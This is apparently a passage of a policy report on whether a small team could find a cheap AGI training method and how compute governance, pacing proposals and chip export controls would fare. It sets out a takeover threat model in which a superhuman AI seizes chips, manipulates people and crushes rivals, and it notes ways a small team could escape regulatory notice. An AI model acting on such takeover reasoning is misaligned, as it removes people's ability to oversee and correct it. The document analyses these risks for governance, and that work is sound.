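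OpenAI's figures show the same unevenness. From March to October 2026, its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing code to run models efficiently. These skills make it quicker to test an idea, but someone still has to come up with the idea.

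Outsiders cannot easily track how quickly this is changing, either. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated public models and concluded that the models' abilities in AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

Doubling the pace of research would be remarkable for what Byrnes expected to remain a tool like a search engine. But METR's finding doesn't refute his prediction that AI agents won't discover the next paradigm, since Anthropic's faster progress has all come within the current one. Byrnes adds that he doesn't much care who finds the method, because he is concerned with what happens afterwards. That is reasonable for his purposes, but whether a small team leads at all depends on who finds it.

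### What AI assistance does for a small team

A small team can buy AI assistance too. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October 2026 at list prices, and researchers at the 90th percentile used $23,000. Over 250 working days a year, ten people would use $6 million worth at the median rate or $58 million at the 90th percentile. A neolab with billions could easily pay that, but a university group could not. The large developers also use their best models before anyone else can buy them. METR learned of three unreleased Anthropic models that had finished training between July and October 2026.

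Setting money aside, AI assistance helps a team only as far as labour can replace computing power. Anthropic's staff guessed that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, while progress roughly doubled. If both figures are right and Anthropic's research computing stayed the same, Whitfill and Wu's formula, with equal weight on labour and computing power, gives an elasticity of substitution (σ) of about 0.55.

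At that value, a laboratory with as many researchers as a large firm but a tenth of its computing power does about 20% as much effective research. If AI makes the researchers on both sides 12 times as productive, the gap widens, because the firm's output rises from 1 to 2 and the small laboratory's only from 0.20 to 0.23.

This is only an illustration, because people tend to overstate how much a tool helps them. If the true gain were fourfold, σ would be 1, and AI would double both labs' output, leaving the ratio unchanged. If Anthropic's research computing grew over the period, as it probably did, σ would be lower than these figures imply and the small lab would do worse.

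Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, is more optimistic about what labour can do. A twofold speed-up from extra labour, without a shortage of computing power, rules out the strongest views on bottlenecks. Davidson still thinks such a shortage could slow progress later. Much progress might also depend on methods that work only at larger scales, and a firm would need ever larger runs to keep finding them. METR reported seeing no major bottleneck over the next year, but it had changed its mind several times as it learned more.

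A lead of a fixed length also matters more when progress is faster. If effective compute grows 30-fold a year, a rival four months behind has about a third as much as the leader. If progress is twice as fast, effective compute grows 900-fold a year and the same rival has about a tenth as much. A feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research would therefore help whoever is ahead when it begins, and the measured signs of one are at the largest firms.

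### Who would end up with advanced AI

How many actors end up with advanced AI depends on whether the leader can go from a convincing result to a system that could stop its rivals before those rivals learn the method and train their own systems. If the leader is too slow, the number of others that follow depends on how much computing power the method requires.

| The leader's system can stop its rivals | Computing power to train a rival system | Likely outcome |
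|---|---|---|
| Before they can copy it | Any amount | One actor dominates |
| Only after they copy it, or never | Tens of thousands of chips | A few large firms |
| Only after they copy it, or never | A few graphics cards | Thousands of capable actors |

Byrnes expects the outcome in the first row, although he also thinks that tens of thousands of groups around the world could train a superhuman system once the method is known. He sees no contradiction, because the first system might prevent the other groups from trying. It would have what he calls a decisive strategic advantage, meaning it could crush or absorb all competition if it chose to.

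His explanation uses "free energy", a term he takes from Christiano and Yudkowsky for unused opportunities to gain power, such as poorly secured chips, profitable businesses nobody has started and people who are easy to manipulate. A far more capable system would see many opportunities that people and existing AI systems can't. It could take over some chips, use them to become more capable, and then take more. By the time the second group finished its training run, most of the opportunities would be gone.

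A short head start matters a lot if the system thinks fast. Byrnes estimates that such a system would do months or years of human thinking in a day. At a hundred days of thought per day, a four-month lead would give it more than 30 years of thinking before a rival exists. But thinking doesn't get a factory built faster, and many plans depend on people who act slowly.

Christiano answers that if weaker AI systems spread widely first, they would use up the free energy, meaning the unexploited opportunities, before a stronger system could. Byrnes replies that even if ordinary AI came first, then genius-level AI, then something far beyond it, at least one of these steps would still open up enough opportunities for the newer AI to overwhelm everything before it. He doubts that publishing all methods would help, since more groups would then move faster and the first to finish would still gain an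 advantage.

The step argument seems incomplete to me. It shows that some stage could bring a large jump in ability, but not that the jump would be big enough to defeat rivals who own most of the world's chips and have strong AI of their own. AI agents were involved in several prominent hacking incidents in 2026, according to The Indian Express, and these have given companies and governments a reason to secure their systems. A lone superhuman system might still win, but it would face defenders who had spent years preparing for weaker systems. Byrnes's scenario of a world much like today's leaves out most of that preparation.

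### The safety case for and against one dominant actor

A single actor with a long lead wouldn't have to race. It could use part of that lead for testing, which Byrnes considers the only way to slow things down deliberately, though he thinks it would add months at best. It could also protect everyone else. Byrnes imagines an AI that secures the world's data centres against dangerous systems and then deletes itself, or one that gives people time to decide what they want and defers to their decision.

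The objection is that everything would then depend on one system and the people who control it. If its goals were wrong, or its owners wanted power, nobody could correct the problem. Joe Carlsmith argues that no AI system should ever be in a position to kill everyone and take over the world. Byrnes agrees that such an advantage would be terrible but doesn't see how to prevent it. A small team would probably have less outside supervision than anyone else who could gain this advantage. Byrnes expects the system to arrive while its developers are still testing, before they release anything and while most people still think the method is irrelevant.

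### A few large firms

This outcome happens only if the new method needs a great deal of computing power, or if large firms find or copy it before the discoverer can use it against them. Of the possible outcomes, it most resembles the present, and I would bet on it given the evidence on how fast methods spread.

The main safety advantage of having few developers is that governments and outside researchers know where to look. METR could spend 11 weeks inside Anthropic only because Anthropic is a known company that agreed to it. A few firms can also negotiate, which ten thousand groups couldn't do. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for the industry to slow down, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, although Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed it.

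The same firms also compete, which encourages each to move before it is ready. METR found that Anthropic's research was speeding up in the same weeks that its chief executive was asking everyone to slow down. Anthropic's redactions may keep dangerous know-how from spreading, as McCandlish argues, but they also prevent the public from judging how fast the risk is growing. A handful of companies that held most of the world's advanced AI would have a great deal of power even if none dominated the others.

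### Thousands of capable actors

Thousands of actors could hold advanced AI if the method is cheap, becomes public and improves slowly enough that the first group can't shut out the rest. This would be an extreme case of what researchers call a multipolar world, one with several comparable powers. Byrnes points out that much of the work on new paradigms is done by researchers who test small models and publish their results, so the method could well become public.

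No single mistake or tyrant would then decide everything, and people who feared one AI system could use another to defend themselves. The danger is that any one of the actors might cause a catastrophe. Suppose five firms each have a 1% chance per year of causing one. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 5%

With 10,000 actors, each a hundred times safer at 0.01%, it is

1 − 0.9999^10,000 ≈ 63%

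To bring the total back down to 5%, each of the 10,000 would have to keep its own risk to about five in a million. The calculation assumes the risks are independent and leaves out defence. If thousands of other actors could detect and stop most attacks, the total would be much lower. If attacking is easier than defending, as it may be with engineered diseases, more defenders would help less.

Michael Nielsen, a scientist whose essay Byrnes cites, emphasises this kind of failure, in which many parties can't agree to hold back from destructive technologies. Byrnes declines to say whether it is worse than a single dominant system. He doubts that a world with thousands of systems would last, because more capable systems can gather more chips and become more capable. He thinks one would eventually win unless something kept the actors roughly equal.

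## What cheap training would do to compute governance

Compute governance means regulating AI through chips, data centres and the amount of computing power that developers use. It relies on the assumption that nobody can build a dangerous system without a great deal of hardware. That assumption would fail if a small team found a method that needed very little hardware, but it would mostly hold if the new method kept improving with more computing power.

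### Why regulators count chips

Governments struggle to control ideas and data sets because anyone can copy them easily, but chips are easier to control. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues argue that regulators can detect large amounts of computing power, measure it and keep it from particular users, and that very few companies supply it.

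Regulators also rely on the large number of chips a developer needs. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP, the rough estimate for Anthropic's Mythos, takes around 160,000 H100s for three months, and a developer can't buy or rent that many without its suppliers knowing.

Whether compute governance still works after a breakthrough depends on the kind of breakthrough. In the "cheap case", a new method needs a thousandth of the computing power of today's methods. Training a system as capable as Mythos would then take 10²⁴ FLOP, which 1,000 rented H100s could perform in two weeks for about $700,000. In the "scalable case", a new method beats today's but still improves with computing power, so whoever has the most chips still gets the strongest system. A real method could fit both cases. The cheap case is a problem for regulators mainly if a small team has the method before the large firms do.

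### Training-compute thresholds

A training-compute threshold puts duties on developers whose training runs exceed a fixed number of operations. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024), the first one in force was in President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked on taking office. California's legislature passed a bill with a threshold in 2024, but the governor vetoed it.

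Several later laws survived. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer must then test the model, protect it from theft, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold and takes effect in January 2027. At the rental prices used earlier, a training run at the EU threshold costs about $7 million and one at the American threshold about $70 million.

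| System | Training compute (FLOP) | EU line (10²⁵) | California and New York line (10²⁶) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | Above | Above |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | Above | Below |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | Below | Below |
| Mythos's abilities in the cheap case | 10²⁴ | Below | Below |
| Byrnes's brain-like AGI | About 10²² | Below | Below |

The thresholds already fail to track capability in some cases. On Epoch AI's figures, DeepSeek-V3.2 scores higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet but took an eighth of the computing power to train, so the EU's presumption covers only Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold for other reasons, such as its test results or number of users. But the act covers models that a company puts on the EU market, so it would not apply to a system that a team used only internally.

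Regulators could lower the compute threshold, but they would soon have too many training runs to examine. If the world's roughly 20 million AI chips all worked like H100s at 40% of their rated speed, they could perform about 5 × 10²⁹ operations a year, enough for at most 5,000 runs of 10²⁶ FLOP, 500,000 runs of 10²⁴ or 50 million runs of 10²². A regulator could examine a few thousand runs, but to find Byrnes's team it would have to search through millions of ordinary commercial and academic jobs.

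Thresholds hold up much better in the scalable case. Suppose the new method is 30 times as efficient as today's. The firms with the most chips would still do the largest runs, so a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would still identify the right companies. But a run just under it would achieve what used to take 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than any known run has used. Regulators would have to lower the threshold to about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to cover the same abilities. A run of that size costs about $2 million, so the rules would apply to more developers, but the strongest systems would still come from the few with the most hardware.

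### The argument over thresholds

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher then at Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relation between computing power and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly. Smaller models kept outperforming larger ones. Developers can also improve a finished model without adding much to its training compute, for instance by letting it reason for longer. Hooker expected the existing thresholds to fail, and recommended thresholds that adjust as the field changes, alongside other measures of risk.

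In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend compute thresholds only as a first filter. Computing power tends to rise with capability, developers can estimate it before training, and outsiders can check it. Heim and Koessler would use the threshold to decide which models deserve a closer look, and other evidence to decide what their developers must do.

Such a filter can safely select too many models, because the closer look will clear the harmless ones, but nobody would examine a dangerous model it left out. Heim and Koessler's defence therefore works in the scalable case, where the most dangerous models are also among the largest, but fails in the cheap case. Hooker's moving threshold also fails there if it still ranks models by computing power, because a small team's run would be near the bottom of any such ranking. Legal scholars at the Institute for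 Law & AI call the general problem "governance misspecification", where a rule uses a measurable stand-in, such as computing power, for what lawmakers care about, and the stand-in doesn't reliably track it.

### Chip export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, though it has loosened some of the rules. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants to tighten them. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), his requests include blocking shipments of chips and chip-making equipment and cutting off remote access from China to data centres. He also wants better protection for model weights and algorithmic secrets. Zvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* says the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills in Congress match his views. 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us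 from AI disaster* says both parties would probably support stronger controls and more action against smuggling.

Export controls limit how many chips a country can get, but with a thousandfold gain in efficiency, a small number would be enough. DeepSeek trained V3 on about 2,000 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. With that gain, the same cluster could train a system with Mythos's abilities in about a week. Export controls also do nothing to stop a team in the United States or an allied country.

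If the new method scaled with compute, export controls would matter more than they do now. Once both the US and China had the method, the difference in chips would decide who got the stronger system, and a steeper scaling curve would make each additional chip more useful. But export controls don't stop the method from spreading. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work. They learn from published techniques, the output of American models, stolen secrets and conversations at parties in San Francisco. A small American team's better method would leak through the same channels.

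### Reports from data centres

The revoked US order also required companies to report any computing cluster able to perform 10²⁰ operations a second, which is about 50,000 H100s at full rated speed. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes a stricter system in which data centres report how customers use them. An international agency modelled on the IAEA, which inspects nuclear sites, would check each country's rules, and countries without certified rules could not import advanced chips.

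In a newer proposal, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) suggest that each AI company log every job on its chips, including who ran it, on what hardware and for how long. The company would sort the jobs into categories such as serving customers, safety research and research that makes models more capable. It would then publish the totals, and an independent auditor would check them. In their example, a company uses 64% of its computing power for capabilities research and 19% for serving customers.

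Verified disclosures of how companies allocate computing power would give regulators far more information than a single number about a final training run, because they cover experiments too. They would work well if the new paradigm scaled with computing power, since the companies worth watching would be the ones that keep the necessary logs. But Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, notes that developers can evade almost any limit on AI research by doing the forbidden work on computing power that nobody monitors. Nobody would be monitoring a small team's computing power, so the team wouldn't need to evade anything.

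Byrnes makes the same point in *Foom & Doom 1*. He thinks it is probably better for governments to know where the giant data centres are and what code they run, but "only marginally helpful", because he expects tens of thousands of groups to be able to use the method. The 1,000 H100s of the cheap case are a fiftieth of the old reporting threshold. Ten H100s for two weeks would cost about $7,000, which a cloud provider would treat as a small customer's bill.

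### Running many copies still takes chips

Defenders of compute governance can reply that running many AIs would still take many chips. A team whose ten H100s ran 80 human-level AIs would need about 125,000 chips to run a million, which would cost $250,000 an hour to rent. Any provider would notice that, so regulators who monitored large users could still notice a small team when it tried to grow.

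The reply is right about the number of copies, and having so few would also slow the team's economic impact. But money might not hold the team back for long. At $2 an hour for a chip that runs eight copies, each copy costs 25 cents an hour. If a copy could earn $10 an hour, it would pay for 40 copies, and the original 80 could soon become 3,200. Growth would then depend on finding customers and on whether cloud providers asked what the chips were for. Byrnes expects the world to have enough chips to run hundreds of millions of human-level AIs almost as soon as AGI exists. That roughly agrees with Epoch AI's count of 20 million chips, which would run 160 million copies at eight per chip.

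Some harms don't require many copies of a system. One system that is much better than any human hacker, or that could help someone design a dangerous virus, would be a serious threat on a single machine. Monitoring large users of compute would therefore help much less against a team that wanted to cause a disaster than against one that wanted to take over markets. It would also come late, because the system would already exist by the time the team rented thousands of chips.

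### Proposals to pace the frontier

"Pacing" means slowing the development of the strongest AI systems so that safety work can keep up. On 30 November 2026, Amodei set out five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Developers would have to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, let in independent evaluators, wait before using a new model to improve its successors, and meet safety standards that get stricter as a model's abilities grow. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the rules would apply to companies at or near the frontier.

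The waiting period is the newest part. It would initially last perhaps 60 to 90 days, and an agency could extend it. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, and has delayed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. Amodei calls that delay "very substantial" among companies that are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

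Outside modelling suggests modest effects. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a 60- to 90-day wait would postpone an AI able to do all AI research by about two months. The six-week delay to pre-training would postpone dangerous abilities by only two or three days, partly because other research continues. These are median results with wide uncertainty. Larsen and Dean estimate that a stricter measure, capping capabilities research at 15% of computing power from January 2027, would gain about a year.

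These proposals target the right companies in the scalable case, but in the cheap case none of them would apply to the small team, and slowing everyone else would give the team more time to finish first. The extra time might not help it much, because if OpenAI kept its 2026 computing budget of $50 billion and spent 15% of it on capabilities research, it would still be spending $7.5 billion a year on that research, half of everything the neolabs pursuing general intelligence have raised. A cap on computing power also gives firms a reason to look for methods that need less of it. Larsen and Dean partly anticipate this by counting experiments on better algorithms towards the cap.

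OpenAI published its own proposal on the same day as Amodei. In it, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, wrote that developers should agree on limits to how far AI exceeds people, and show that they have enough safeguards before passing each one. They favour tracking progress with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

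A METR employee whom Zvi quotes, writing in a personal capacity, prefers perplexity to computing power as a measure because efficiency gains seem to be a large part of the recent acceleration. If a new architecture predicted text as well as today's best models with a thousandth of the computing power, its perplexity would show that it matched them, but its FLOP count would not.

Comparing companies would be difficult, though. Davidmanheim (2026) notes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's tokenizer splits text into many more tokens per word, which lowers its per-token score. Suppose two models are equally uncertain about a passage, with a total loss of 1,000. If one splits the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,700, their scores are 0.77 and 0.59. Dividing the loss by characters instead of tokens would solve this, but no similar correction exists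 for a system that doesn't predict text. V-JEPA 2 has no perplexity on text, and a brain-like learner might not have a meaningful one either. Altman and Brockman do say that the standards must suit different technical approaches.

Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that American courts could treat an agreement between AI companies to slow down as an illegal agreement between competitors to restrict output. Existing exemptions give only partial protection, so Congress might have to create a new one. An agreement among five firms would be hard to negotiate, and one among every group able to rent 1,000 chips would be practically impossible.

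### Thresholds on capability and rules for companies

A capability threshold would apply to a dangerous system whatever its training cost. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests measuring models with a combined score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, preferably with private tests that developers can't prepare for. It also suggests limiting companies to older models for AI research, perhaps ones that finished training at least nine months earlier. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

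Such rules would make the small team's system illegal or subject to testing, but somebody would still have to find it. Timing is another problem, because a developer can calculate computing power before training but can test a model's abilities only once the model, or an early version of it, exists. If Byrnes is right that a single run of about a week might turn an unimpressive system into a superhuman one, a test at the end would come too late.

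Some rules apply to companies instead of models. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for such rules in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), on the grounds that much of the risk comes from what a developer does as a whole, including research it never releases. A threshold based on research spending would cover a neolab that spent $1 billion a year on chips, even if its method needed only small training runs. It would miss a dozen people with $700,000, unless it were so low that it also covered thousands of ordinary start-ups.

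Revenue is a worse trigger. California's heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. SSI has raised about $8 billion but has nothing to sell, so it could train a model with well over 10²⁶ FLOP and still avoid those duties. Lawmakers could fix this by counting money raised or spent.

### Limits on research

If the danger comes from a new idea, governments could restrict research that might lead to it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft treaty for this in November 2025. It would outlaw research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify, which would include many improvements in efficiency. It would also ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require countries to declare those above 10²², and require any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s to be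 in a monitored facility.

The proposed limits are clearly meant to cover cheap training. They are thousands of times stricter than the American ones, and would expose the team with 1,000 H100s. But Byrnes's ten H100s running for two weeks would fall just under both the 16-chip and the 10²² FLOP thresholds. Only the ban on research would cover that team, and inspectors would find compliance with it harder to verify than a limit on chips.

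A ban on research that might lead to AGI would severely restrict useful work, because researchers improve learning algorithms for medicine, robotics and ordinary software, and nobody can say in advance which improvement might lead to AGI. Governments would have to police small experiments on ordinary computers, and any country that refused to join could continue the research. Byrnes calls regulating people who play with small models and post their results online "a hell of an ask", and considers it too unlikely to be worth discussing.

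He also expects the researchers he worries about to escape notice by presenting their work as safety research. He argues that people who campaign against AI usually campaign against language models, so someone who wants to replace language models can sincerely claim to be on their side. Such researchers already describe their work with words like "controllability" and "robustness", so a regulator that trusted those labels might fund the work it meant to restrict.

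### Publication norms

A milder option is for researchers to voluntarily withhold dangerous results. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024) noted that abilities could spread to other developers more slowly if leading companies withheld their methods, and many have since done so. Keeping a new paradigm secret could delay the thousands of imitators who would follow a public breakthrough.

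Secrecy would also make it harder for outsiders to learn that a new method exists. If the discoverers published early results, other researchers could repeat them, and a government would have some warning. Otherwise, the first sign might be the finished system. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* argues for more openness from the large companies, so that outside experts can study trends and improve safety work. OpenAI published a detailed account of GPT-3 in 2020, and Google published detailed scaling laws in 2022.

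One compromise would be for researchers to tell a government agency about a surprising result before publishing it, as security researchers do when they first report a software flaw privately. This would depend on the researchers recognising what they had found and trusting the agency, and on the agency keeping the secret.

### Which rules would reveal a small team

The table applies the rules to three hypothetical teams. The third is a neolab that spends about $480 million on one final training run, as SSI could.

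| Rule | 10 H100s for two weeks (10²² FLOP) | 1,000 H100s for two weeks (10²⁴ FLOP) | 110,000 H100s for three months (7 × 10²⁶ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU threshold | No | No | Yes, if it puts the model on the EU market |
| California and New York thresholds | No | No | Yes |
| Cluster reports under the revoked US order | No | No | Yes |
| Amodei's five principles | No | No | Probably, if regulators count it as near the frontier |
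| MIRI's draft treaty, limits on chips and training | No | Yes | Yes |

Almost any serious rule would reveal the neolab. The team with 1,000 chips would stay hidden unless governments adopted something close to MIRI's treaty or made cloud providers report customers of that size. No rule based on computing power would reveal the team with ten chips.

People could still reveal a small team's project. A member might leave and talk, an investor might ask for advice, or a customer might notice abilities that no known model has. 80,000 Hours thinks Congress might support whistleblower protection for AI staff by a large majority, and such a law would cost little. It would need to cover people outside the largest firms and tell them whom to contact. This seems the most practical way to find a very small team, though a handful of loyal friends might never report their own project.

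### Preparing defences

Governments can also prepare for dangerous systems without knowing who will build them. They can secure software and data centres, watch for new diseases, and stockpile vaccines and protective equipment. The Institute for Progress (IFP) includes this kind of resilience in its version of pacing, which would give companies incentives to move computing power and staff away from automated AI research if it passed a danger threshold. Companies could use them instead to spread existing AI through the economy or to make further automation safer, which includes strengthening society's defences.

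Defences work best in the scalable case, because the largest firms would reach dangerous abilities first and others would follow later. If the computing power needed falls tenfold a year, a group with a thousandth of the leader's hardware reaches the leader's current level in about three years. In that time, companies could use the leader's system to find and fix weaknesses in software before attackers had anything as good.

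If AGI were cheap to train, it might arrive without warning, so defences would have to be in place beforehand. Governments would have to spend money on a threat that might never appear, although better security and disease monitoring would be useful anyway. Defences also can't cover everything, and they would help much more against a system somewhat better than today's than against the overwhelming one Byrnes expects.
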